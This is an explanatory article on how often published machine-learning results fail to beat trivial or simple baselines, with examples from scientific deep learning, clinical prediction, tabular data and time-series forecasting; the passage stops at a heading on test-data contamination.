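# How often impressive AI results fail to beat trivial baselines

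## What is a trivial baseline, and what does a comparison with one show?

In machine learning, a baseline is the method or condition with which researchers compare a new result. A score means little without one. In settled weather, a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature to within two degrees may be no more accurate than the rule "same as today", and weather forecasters have long judged their models by how far they improve on such rules. Over the past decade, researchers in many parts of AI have gone back to published advances and compared them with simple baselines. Some of the advances held up, and others shrank or vanished. In software engineering alone, *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) lists four lines of work in which a heavy method's published advantage shrank when it was tested against a carefully built simple one.

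How bad it is for a new method to lose to a baseline depends on the baseline. Losing to a constant guess is a serious failure, but losing to a linear model that somebody spent a week tuning may only be embarrassing. Both results tend to be described as "fails to beat trivial baselines", so it helps to distinguish them.

| Comparison | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | A rule that learns almost nothing, such as a constant guess, a repeat of the last value, or an agent that takes no action | Did the method get anything useful out of its inputs? |
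| Simple baseline | A cheap, well-known method that does learn from data, such as a linear model or nearest neighbours | Did the task need the extra complexity? |
| Strong baseline | The best existing method for the task, tuned with as much care as the new one | Is this an advance on what people already had? |
| Random control | The same method with random values in place of its learned part | Did the learning matter? |
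| Ablation | The same method without one of its parts | Does that part contribute? |

A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, and a nearest-neighbours model predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases. A simple baseline can also be a strong one, because on some tasks the best existing method is a linear model. Any baseline becomes weak if researchers choose it badly, leave it untuned or measure it wrongly, and the new method then looks better than it is.

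### What a constant guess can score

If 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" every time is right about the other 950. Its accuracy is 95%, but it finds nobody who is ill. A model with 96% accuracy is right about ten more patients, which is a small gain for one that may have been expensive to train.

Accuracy also doesn't show how a model improved on the constant guess. One model could reach 96% by flagging ten of the ill patients and no healthy ones, and another by flagging 30 ill patients and 20 healthy ones. Cohen's kappa distinguishes the two. It subtracts from a model's accuracy the accuracy expected by chance if the same mix of answers were assigned to patients at random, then divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. The constant guess gets 0, the first model 0.32 and the second 0.58. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*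 (2022) points out that a constant guess always gets the same kappa, while its accuracy varies. Without such a correction, the reader has to know how common each answer is. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a model whose 97% accuracy looks good but is below the 99% that the constant guess scores.

The best constant guess depends on how the test counts errors. It is the most common class when an answer is simply right or wrong, the mean when the test squares the errors, and the median when it uses their absolute size. *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* (Atanov, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "blind guess". A single constant for the whole population may still be too easy to beat. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017) examined models that predict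 people's stress and happiness. The models did much better than a baseline that treats everybody as the average person, but they were typically only slightly better than guessing that each person is in their own usual state.

A baseline that does nothing can also be competitive. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described a quiz of 6,000 factual questions on which a language model may decline to answer. The score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions), so a model that declines every question gets 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but roughly 49% incorrectly, for a score of about −10. If the penalty for a wrong answer were halved, the same answers would score about +14. The baseline's rank therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the models, and the right penalty depends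 on what people use the answers for. The best models have since scored well above 0, with top scores of 54, 48 and 46 on the revised question set in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Beating a trivial baseline supports only a narrow claim. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) says that the information gained by beating a "dummy" classifier, which follows fixed rules and learns nothing, can be zero. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) argue in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* that a paper needs an uninformed baseline to claim that its method beats guessing, and the best existing method to claim that it beats the state of the art. They checked 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, and found that 91% reported no uninformed baseline, while 55% did report a state-of-the-art one. The missing uninformed baselines are less of a problem than the 91% suggests, because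 any reader can work out that guessing scores 10% on a test with ten equally common classes. It is harder for readers to work out how the best existing method would have scored.

### How far a simple method gets

Suppose that on some test a constant guess scores 60, a linear model 78 and a new deep-learning model 80. Someone who sees only the 60 and the 80 will credit deep learning with a gain of 20 points. The linear model had already made 18 of them. The normalised score puts this as a share of the distance between a trivial baseline and a reference result:

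normalised score = (method − trivial) / (reference − trivial)

With the new model as the reference, the linear model scores (78 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 18/20, or 90%. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. It also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign. A score of 0% means the simple method did no better than the trivial baseline, and a score above 100% means it beat the new model.

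The number depends on which scores are chosen as the ends of the scale. If a cleverer trivial rule scored 76 on the same test and replaced the constant guess at the bottom, the linear model would cover only half the distance, (78 − 76) / (80 − 76). If the constant guess stayed at the bottom and the top were a perfect 100, the linear model would cover 45% and the new model 50%. A small remaining gap can also matter more than its size suggests. If the linear model scored 98 and the new one 99.8, with the constant guess still at 60, the linear model would cover 95% of the distance to the new model but make ten times as many mistakes, which could decide which of the two to use in a medical device.

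Most of the evidence that people cite for "trivial baselines win" concerns the 78 in this example, not the 60. Even baselines described as "simple" can be capable methods. In the audit of 36 journal studies for which Ellington and colleagues devised their measure, 85 of the 157 working baseline programs used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used a neural-network library. A model that loses to one of these may still have learned a lot from its data, and the loss shows only that its extra complexity did not improve accuracy on that test. But if a model loses to a constant guess, its users would have done better on that measure by ignoring the inputs.

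### Random controls and ablations

An ablation removes one component of a method at a time to see how the result changes. In *Backing off towards simplicity*, the researcher Smerity complained that large, slow models make proper ablations impractical, so nobody knows which of their many parts help. Even thorough ablations compare a method only with cut-down versions of itself, so they can show that every part helps in a system that still does worse than a linear model.

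Random controls test how much of a result comes from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for splitting a language model's internal activity into readable features scored 0.90 for interpretability when fully trained and 0.87 with parts frozen at random values. Atanov and colleagues measure the benefit of pre-training by comparing a pre-trained network with an otherwise identical one trained from random starting weights.

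Researchers can also randomise the training signal. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics, by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its answers and shifts towards whatever earned them. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. On these figures, about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the rewards being right.

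Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. The rewards often did nothing for other families of models, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains largely vanished on a newer exam, AIME 2025. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Another is contamination, which means that a model's training data included test data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. A third is that the gains depended on the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

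The starting score may also be too low, and a low baseline can exaggerate a debunking as well as an advance. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, mentions critics who put the untrained model at 64.3%, where the published comparison had 49.4%. If they are right and the final scores stand, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Random rewards could then account for under half of the gain from correct rewards, rather than three quarters.

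### Three findings that people confuse

How to respond to criticism of a published result depends on whether critics have shown that its comparison was weak, that the new method lost to a stronger baseline, or that the benchmark can be passed without the skill it is meant to test.

A weak comparison doesn't show how large an advance is. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes a common kind, in which researchers search for the best settings for their own method but run its rivals on the defaults. The method may still be better in a fair comparison. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) measured the effect of weak comparisons for systems that combine several ready-made models, using either the models' internal features or only their predictions. Features beat a short list of prediction-only baselines by 0.232 on one dataset and 0.179 on another, on a scale where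 1 is perfect. Against a fuller list, features still led, but by only 0.060 and 0.105. Duplicate rows in the training data caused part of the exaggeration, and removing them eliminated most of it on the second dataset.

Losing to the comparison method is a stronger finding, since it gives a reason to prefer that method. In *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024), a well-constructed baseline for predicting deaths from COVID-19 outperformed both a published deep-learning model and the baseline in that model's original paper. A published lead can also disappear because the new method's own score fails to reproduce. One new method for finding pen marks, air bubbles and blur on scanned tissue slides had a published score of 0.784, against 0.762 for an existing program called GrandQC. When *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) repeated the comparison, GrandQC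 scored 0.755, close to its published figure, but the new method scored lower than GrandQC overall and on all four types of artifact, even though its thresholds were tuned on the test set. The re-run used a reconstruction of the new method, so some of the shortfall may come from the rebuilding.

If a model can pass a benchmark without the skill the benchmark is meant to test, the test is flawed and every score on it is harder to interpret. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions kept out of its training, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten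 percent on average.

That text-only model is strong evidence that the wording of the questions gives answers away. The 70–80% figure is weaker evidence because it doesn't account for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80% on four-option questions with the images and 60% without. It has kept 75% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores gives a normalised score of (60 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 64%. The problem also varies greatly by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy across ten domains. These results don't show that the models are unable to interpret images, but they do show that on some of these tests the models score almost as well without them.

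### Ties, and results that need no baseline

When a new method ties with a baseline, the usual rule, which *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* also gives, is to prefer the simpler one. A tie is often a failure for a new method that needs much more computation, but sometimes the new method needs less. Király and colleagues count a method as useful if it matches existing accuracy and improves on something else, such as running time. Smerity gives the example of a network for modelling text. Smerity and a colleague expected it to be fast but no more accurate than the standard design of the day, and it achieved comparable results in a fraction of the time.

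A model that only ties with a baseline can also be useful where no such baseline is available. Suppose a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks) only matches a specialised formula on each of fifty tasks, but has had no training on any of them. It may be the only option for another task where nobody has the data to fit a formula, and a comparison on the first fifty doesn't measure that advantage.

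Some results can be verified without a baseline. If an AI system produces a proof of a theorem, a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check each step, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a simpler method could have found it. Similarly, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. A baseline would still help in judging the system, because if trial and error finds the same proof in an afternoon, the proof is poor evidence of mathematical skill.

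## How often do published results fall to a simple baseline when someone checks?

The best available estimate for deep learning in the sciences is about one in three. It comes from the October 2026 audit by Ellington and colleagues, who took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals and had a language model write a simple baseline for each. The baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning model on 12 of the tasks. Lists of debunked results can't provide such an estimate because they leave out the results that held up when checked.

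### Thirty-six papers from leading journals

The papers came out between January 2024 and September 2026. Ellington and colleagues wanted several tasks from each of eight scientific fields, and they used the first complete set of papers that provided them, without considering any baseline results. The tasks include predicting how well a compound dissolves and predicting finger force from neural recordings. For each task, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. Claude had to write one program that would finish within 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without internet access or pre-trained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

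The baseline's normalised score, where 100% is a tie with the published model, had a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% across tasks. The baseline tied or beat the published model on 12 tasks and scored at least 95.5% on six more, which together make up half of the tasks.

None of the 36 published models lost to the trivial predictor. This is weak evidence about how often such losses happen, because the normalised score makes sense only when the published model beats the trivial predictor, so a task where it lost wouldn't have fitted the design. Still, these 36 models had clearly learned something from their data. The audit casts doubt on whether a third of them needed to be so complicated, though that depends on what counts as simple, since many of the baselines were boosted trees or neural networks.

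The figure of one in three is also imprecise. If the 36 tasks were a random sample of such papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 50%. The cut-off at 100% adds noise, because the five attempts at a task typically spanned about ten points, and a task with a median of 98% could easily have landed on the other side. Scores on some tasks are especially sensitive to small changes in error. For solubility, a constant guess has an error of 1.10 and the published model 0.95, so changing the baseline's error by only 0.015 moves its score by ten points.

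Some features of the audit favour the baselines. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors, and the researchers left these out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%, though the median stays at 95.5%. Claude could also read the published score in the documentation for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and it may have seen the papers or datasets during training.

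A second experiment suggests that these last two advantages were small. On nine tasks, four of them from the original 36, the researchers withheld the documentation and masked the scores in the papers. The median was still 88% with the full text of the paper and 82% with none of it. When they also removed the training data, leaving only the abstract and the test inputs, the median fell to 17%, so Claude was getting most of its accuracy from the data rather than from memory.

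Other features put the baselines at a disadvantage. A single half-hour program allows little tuning, and the published models had often been tuned far more. In one study, the score to beat was the best of 488 configurations. When Claude could revise its work for five hours, the mean on the nine tasks rose from 88% to 96%, although with so few tasks the rise could be due to chance.

The baseline covered less than half the distance on six tasks. All six supplied raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates, which a program has to convert into useful features before decision trees can do much with them. The baseline scored near 100% on other tasks with the same kinds of input, so such inputs don't always require deep learning. Knowing how to set up the problem can matter more than the kind of input. On the finger-force task, the baseline scored 101% when Claude had instructions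 in the documentation to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Without those instructions it scored 15%, and an auditor who stopped there would have reported a large advance for deep learning.

### Foundation models in specialised fields

Ellington and colleagues didn't let their baselines use pre-trained models. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested whether pre-training was worthwhile. They chose genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting because each had at least five foundation models and a standard set of tests. Many papers introducing these models had compared them only with other foundation models.

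The baselines for genomics and satellite images were convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the data. An automated search chose the size and spacing of the filters for each task, using only that task's data. The forecasting baseline was linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones.

| Field | Tasks | Best foundation model | Tuned baseline | Best untuned baseline |
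|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (average score, higher is better) | 18 | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.694 |
| Satellite images (average score, higher is better) | 9 | 78.80 | 77.85 | 75.73 |
| Forecasting (average error, lower is better) | 28 | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.556 |

The tuned baseline won only in genomics, where its lead came largely from one group of tasks, on chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. Its average rank there was almost the same as the best foundation model's (3.69 against 3.81). In the other two fields, the best foundation model was slightly ahead. That is still a small benefit from pre-training, given how small the baselines were. The forecasting baseline had 513 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The genomics baseline had at most 10.5 million, while one of the foundation models it beat had 2.5 billion.

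Tuning made most of the difference for satellite images. An untuned network of the kind the search started from scored 73.97, and the search closed 80% of the gap between that score and the best foundation model's. In forecasting, the existing automatic baseline had an error of 0.896, far worse than any foundation model, because it normally looked back no more than five steps. Xu and colleagues removed one of its components and let it look back up to 512 steps, which reduced the error to 0.551. Anyone who had used the unmodified software as the baseline would have credited pre-training with an enormous gain.

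The comparison may also have put the foundation models at a disadvantage. When Xu and colleagues retrained the satellite models, they consistently got lower scores than the original papers reported, so the foundation models' true lead may be larger. Foundation models are also supposed to be most useful when data are scarce, and most of these tests supplied plenty. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data, and only one foundation model beat the baseline in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics. They didn't test exploratory uses, such as searching a genome for patterns that nobody has labelled, and a tie on prediction isn't evidence of how the models would perform there.

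### Clinical prediction since 2019

An older audit, from medicine, shows how much the answer can depend on the quality of the comparison. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies published in 2016 and 2017 that used both machine learning and logistic regression to predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that converts a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability. The studies contained 282 usable comparisons.

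The measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Overall, machine learning scored higher. The reviewers then looked for five signs of bias, such as giving the two methods different predictors, or testing a model on data also used to tune it. In the 137 comparisons where they found such a sign or couldn't rule one out, machine learning scored higher by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the other 145 comparisons, the average difference was 0.00.

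The 95% confidence interval for the average in the cleaner comparisons runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so where logistic regression gets 0.75, machine learning might on average get from about 0.71 to 0.78. The result also reflects the methods of its time, most commonly single decision trees, averages of many trees, support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two groups) and neural networks, nearly all with one hidden layer. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and the review excluded medical images.

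Later reviews of particular conditions have mostly found small leads for machine learning that could be due to chance. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found an average AUC of 0.76 for machine learning and 0.75 for logistic regression. *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* (Nayebirad and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps in predicting outcomes after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. For short-term death, machine learning had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.85 for conventional methods. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and 70% of the studies of short-term death had a high risk of bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) put machine learning ahead by 0.85 to 0.78 in predicting a complication of stomach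 surgery, but only two of its studies used machine learning.

A non-significant lead doesn't prove a tie, and several of these leads would matter to patients if they were real. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, think that whether machine learning beats logistic regression depends on the dataset. Clinical tables tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen predictors, which suits logistic regression. They also point out that the 2019 review compared only AUC. A model can rank patients well and still predict double the true risk for every one of them, and 79% of the studies in that review didn't report whether the predicted risks were accurate.

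*Stronger Baseline Models*, the 2024 re-examination that included the COVID-19 death model, took five well-cited medical papers, and its other four cases show how rarely a check ends in a plain win or loss:

- **Positive COVID-19 tests.** The original paper used gradient-boosted trees and reported no baseline at all. Logistic regression with a few squared terms did about equally well.
- **Heart disease.** A rebuilt version of the published neural network reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for logistic regression. The original test set was a tenth of 303 patients, and on a test set of that size the gap is one patient. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression led by 74% to 70%.
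- **Death after stomach-cancer surgery.** The published combination of models kept a small lead, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.75.
- **Sepsis.** This was a public competition, and the winning entry had an AUC of 0.868 on data from the two hospitals that supplied the training set. At a third hospital, all five top teams scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness. A program that never raises an alarm scores exactly zero.

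A trivial baseline therefore did better on sepsis, and nobody would have seen this without data from a new hospital. A trivial baseline also had higher accuracy than the published models in both studies of deaths. Among the COVID-19 patients, 1.83% died, so predicting survival every time would be about 98% accurate, compared with just over 90% for the published model. After stomach-cancer surgery, 8.8% of patients died, so the same rule would be about 91% accurate, compared with 84% for the model. Both models still ranked patients better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.77.

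### How the verdict on tabular data changed

Even a sound conclusion can go out of date, as one did for tables of numbers and categories, such as patient records or loan applications. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets. The tree-based models still did better on medium-sized datasets, even after an extensive search for better settings.

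Foundation models for tables have since overtaken trees on many datasets of that size. The best known is TabPFN, which is trained only on artificial tables. Given a new dataset, it reads the rows with known answers alongside the rows without them and fills in the missing answers in one pass, with no further training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's own report, version 1 worked on up to 1,000 rows, and version 2 was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. The company says version 3, released in May 2026, beats trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows.

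Broader tests support part of this. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models with eight older methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models led on small datasets, and on those where the test rows were a random sample of the whole. They lost to trees and ordinary neural networks when the test held back entire groups, as when a model trained on some hospitals has to predict for a new one. They also lost on tables with more than 100,000 rows, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't run two of the three foundation models on tables of that size, and gave them the score of an untuned random forest instead. They also tested TabPFN-2.6, and Prior Labs says the next version can handle a million rows.

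TabPFN-3 has won some direct comparisons and lost others. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), it beat logistic regression at predicting whether borrowers would default on all 14 datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared it with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, on medical data. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on public datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but the margins were within the noise. XGBoost won more clearly on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. *OmniTabBench* (2026) found that no family of methods was always best across 3,030 datasets, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes from a review of the literature that the foundation models' advantage is narrow.

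So "trees beat deep learning on tables" was a fair summary in 2022, but it no longer is for small and medium-sized tables, unless the model has to work on groups it hasn't seen. On a table of a few thousand rows, gradient-boosted trees may now be a weak baseline, and an auditor may need to use a foundation model that takes seconds to run. The audit of 36 journal papers excluded pre-trained models, so its baselines for such tasks may have been weaker than they could have been.

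### What distorts the rate

Researchers tend to re-examine results that already look doubtful. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 published advances would lose to a simple baseline, and that researchers check half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80. Of the 18 results they check, 10 will fail, or 56%. Suppose also that they publish every failure but only half of the confirmations, because failures are more newsworthy. Readers will then see 10 failures out of 14 published checks, or 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

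These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong either effect is in machine learning, but they show why we can't calculate a failure rate from a string of debunkings. In *Can AI be Easy?*, Tim Menzies and colleagues recall that when they checked a sophisticated method against a simpler one, more often than not they had switched to the simpler one a year later. That is useful testimony from people with long experience, but it doesn't count the methods they never thought to check.

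Audits can cover only reproducible work, which probably makes the measured failure rate too low. Ellington and colleagues could use only studies with public data, and Xu and colleagues left the forecasting model Time-LLM out of their main comparison because neither they nor earlier researchers could reliably reproduce its results. If scientists who share their data and code also make more careful comparisons, the papers that nobody can check will be worse than the audited ones.

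Each audit also has its own gaps. Christodoulou and colleagues registered their protocol and included every eligible study they could obtain, which protects against picking suspicious cases. But only studies that had tried logistic regression themselves were eligible, so the review missed papers with no baseline, such as the one on COVID-19 tests. The five medical papers in *Stronger Baseline Models* had to meet published criteria for recency, citations and access to data, but many other papers must have met them too. Of the four audits, the one by Ellington and colleagues is the best protected against picking suspicious cases, because they chose their tasks without reference to any baseline score.

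Rates from single fields don't all measure the same thing. Simpler methods beat 11 of the 12 neural recommender systems that one group could reproduce. Another group found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to beat standard equation solvers had used a weak baseline. That count doesn't show how many of the 60 would have lost to a strong one.

Auditors can also have a stake in the answer. Menzies and colleagues distribute a toolkit of simple methods, and Prior Labs sells access to the model that its report ranks first. *Beyond IID* is more persuasive because it reports that trees and older neural networks do better on unseen groups, even though at least one of its authors is affiliated with Prior Labs.

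## Do large models forecast time series better than classical formulas?

The newest large models forecast better than classical formulas on some kinds of data but not on others. A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use. In 2022, researchers found that a single linear layer beat five leading neural networks on all nine standard datasets. Large models have since improved a lot. TimesFM-3, a foundation model that Google released in August 2026, is about as accurate overall as ARIMA, a statistical method that forecasters have used since the 1970s. TimesFM-3 does better on series with very short histories and worse on some strongly seasonal ones.

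### The classical methods

The naive forecast repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure. Neither rule estimates anything from the data, although the seasonal one requires knowing how long the cycle is.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. If the estimate is 100, the new observation is 110 and the method moves 30% of the way, the new estimate is 103. Older observations therefore count for less and less. Fuller versions update a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way, and a program called automatic ETS chooses among them.

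ARIMA predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series drifts up or down, ARIMA uses the changes from one period to the next instead of the values. Seasonal ARIMA adds values and errors from one or more cycles earlier. Automatic ARIMA selects how many past values and errors to use and then estimates their weights.

### Scaling errors with MASE

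Nobody can sensibly average an error in megawatts with an error in dollars. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) gets round this by dividing a method's average error by the average error that the naive method would have made on the past data:

MASE = (mean absolute error of the forecasts) / (mean absolute error of the naive method on past data)

For seasonal data, the bottom of the fraction uses the seasonal naive method.

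Suppose a shop sold 10, 12, 11, 14 and 12 units over five weeks. Using the previous week's figure as the forecast would have given errors of 2, 1, 3 and 2 units, an average of 2. A model then forecasts 14 and 13 for the next two weeks, and the shop sells 13 and 11. The model's errors are 1 and 2, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Despite that score, the model did not beat the naive method. Repeating 12 for both weeks would have been wrong by 1 each time, for a MASE of 0.5. The denominator measures how hard the past was to predict, and these two weeks were easier. To see whether a model beat the naive method, a reader needs the naive method's score on the test period.

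### One linear layer against five Transformers

By 2022, several groups had adapted the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. They compared it with older methods that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in as an input, so errors build up. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that much of the Transformers' gain came from predicting all the steps at once, so they built a very simple model that also does this.

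The linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the last 336 values. Each future step has its own 336 weights, shared across all the series in a dataset, so forecasting 96 steps takes 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. The NLinear variant subtracts the latest value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of the series shifts. The DLinear variant splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder, and fits a linear layer to each.

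Zeng and colleagues compared their linear models with five Transformers (FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer, Pyraformer and LogTrans) on nine datasets, at four forecast horizons each. Four of the datasets contain readings from electrical transformers, and the others cover road traffic, electricity use, exchange rates, weather and flu-like illness. The best linear model had a lower squared error than the best Transformer in all 36 comparisons, by between 1% and 48%.

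On exchange rates, the trivial baseline of repeating the last value beat every Transformer by 31–45%. On electricity use, its error was about eight times FEDformer's, but repeating the last hour is a poor way to forecast a series with a daily cycle. The seasonal naive forecast, which the researchers didn't include, would have been a fairer trivial baseline.

They also shuffled the past values before giving them to the models. On exchange rates, this hardly changed the errors of the three Transformers they tested, while the linear model's error rose by 27%. The Transformers evidently made almost no use of the values' order. On one of the electrical datasets, which has clearer cycles, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73% and Autoformer's by 57%, but Informer's by only 2%.

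In the main comparison, the linear models were given 336 past values and the Transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because the linear models improved with a longer history, while the Transformers stayed the same or got worse. In their supplementary tests, a linear model that was also given only 96 values still beat the best Transformer by 35–43% on exchange rates, but its error on the electrical dataset ETTh1 was 2–6% higher than FEDformer's. Part of the linear models' original lead therefore came from their ability to use a longer history.

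A later Transformer, PatchTST (2023), has overtaken the linear models. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) gave PatchTST and DLinear the same inputs on four datasets, and PatchTST's squared error was 11–20% lower. The 2022 result was a sound criticism of five particular models, but it didn't show that Transformers can't forecast.

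### Forecasters with the language model removed

Other groups reused language models themselves, hoping that a network trained to continue sequences of words could also continue sequences of numbers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three such forecasters, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. Each converts a series into inputs for GPT-2 or LLaMA, then converts the model's output into a forecast.

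Tan and colleagues made three cut-down versions of each forecaster. One had no language model, and the other two had a small, untrained piece of a Transformer in its place. They then trained all the versions on 13 datasets and scored them with two error measures, for 26 comparisons per forecaster. At least one cut-down version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

These counts are biased toward the cut-down versions, because three of them compete with one original. If all four were equally good, the original would come first in about 6.5 of the 26 comparisons by chance. OneFitsAll came first in 7, so its language model made no visible difference. Time-LLM did worse than chance would predict, and removing its language model without replacing it lowered the mean absolute error on 8 of the 13 datasets. On the weather data, Time-LLM took about 50 hours to train, while the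 cut-down versions took about two minutes.

The researchers got a similar result when they replaced the language model's weights in CALF with random values and trained it from scratch. Of four variants, this one had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons and the original, with its pretrained language model, had the lowest in 3, though most of the differences were tiny. The language model didn't clearly help when data were scarce either. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM did about as well as the version without a language model, and CALF mostly did worse than its cut-down versions.

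The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that removing a language model while also changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system. Tan and colleagues avoided this by leaving the other components unchanged. Their finding covers forecasts from numbers alone, and they expect language models to be more useful on tasks that combine numbers with text.

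### Why the standard datasets favour simple methods

Most of the nine standard datasets have strong, regular cycles. Roads fill up every weekday morning, electricity use falls every night, and flu returns every winter. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) plots five of the datasets and shows that the cycles continue from the training period into the test period. After capturing the cycle, a method has only a slow trend left to predict, and a linear model can do both. SparseTSF, a model that separates out the cycle, is competitive with far larger networks on these datasets and uses fewer than 1,000 parameters.

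Exchange rates are the exception. They have no obvious cycle to learn, and it is hard to forecast them better than by repeating the latest value. The standard datasets contain few of the sudden breaks and changes in volatility that make forecasting hard in finance or medicine, so they are a poor test of whether deep learning would help there. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to add data with these features and to include classical baselines that suit the data in every paper on deep-learning forecasters.

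Moretti and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, think that better data and fair tuning aren't enough. Published models differ in several ways at once, so a comparison of whole systems can credit the wrong part. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Calendar information.** Some models receive the hour and day as extra inputs and others don't. Adding them cut PatchTST's squared error on solar power from 0.225 to 0.196.
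- **Weights for individual series.** Giving each series some parameters of its own cut the error of a model called iTransformer on electricity use from 0.154 to 0.139. On traffic, the same change raised it from 0.409 to 0.435.
- **Links between series.** iTransformer's distinctive feature is a component that relates different series to one another. Replacing it with a plain layer changed the error by less than 1% on three datasets and lowered it by 7% on the fourth.

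The first two effects are as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a new architecture. When these choices were the same for every model, a plain neural network came close to the leading models on most of the datasets. On the weather data, a linear model with separate weights for each series had the lowest squared error.

Moretti and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that competitions between whole systems have driven progress efficiently in other fields, such as image recognition and protein folding. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast may not care which component produced it. But a researcher who wants to build on the result needs to know, as does anyone choosing between a large model and a small one with better inputs.

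### When the test data were in the training data

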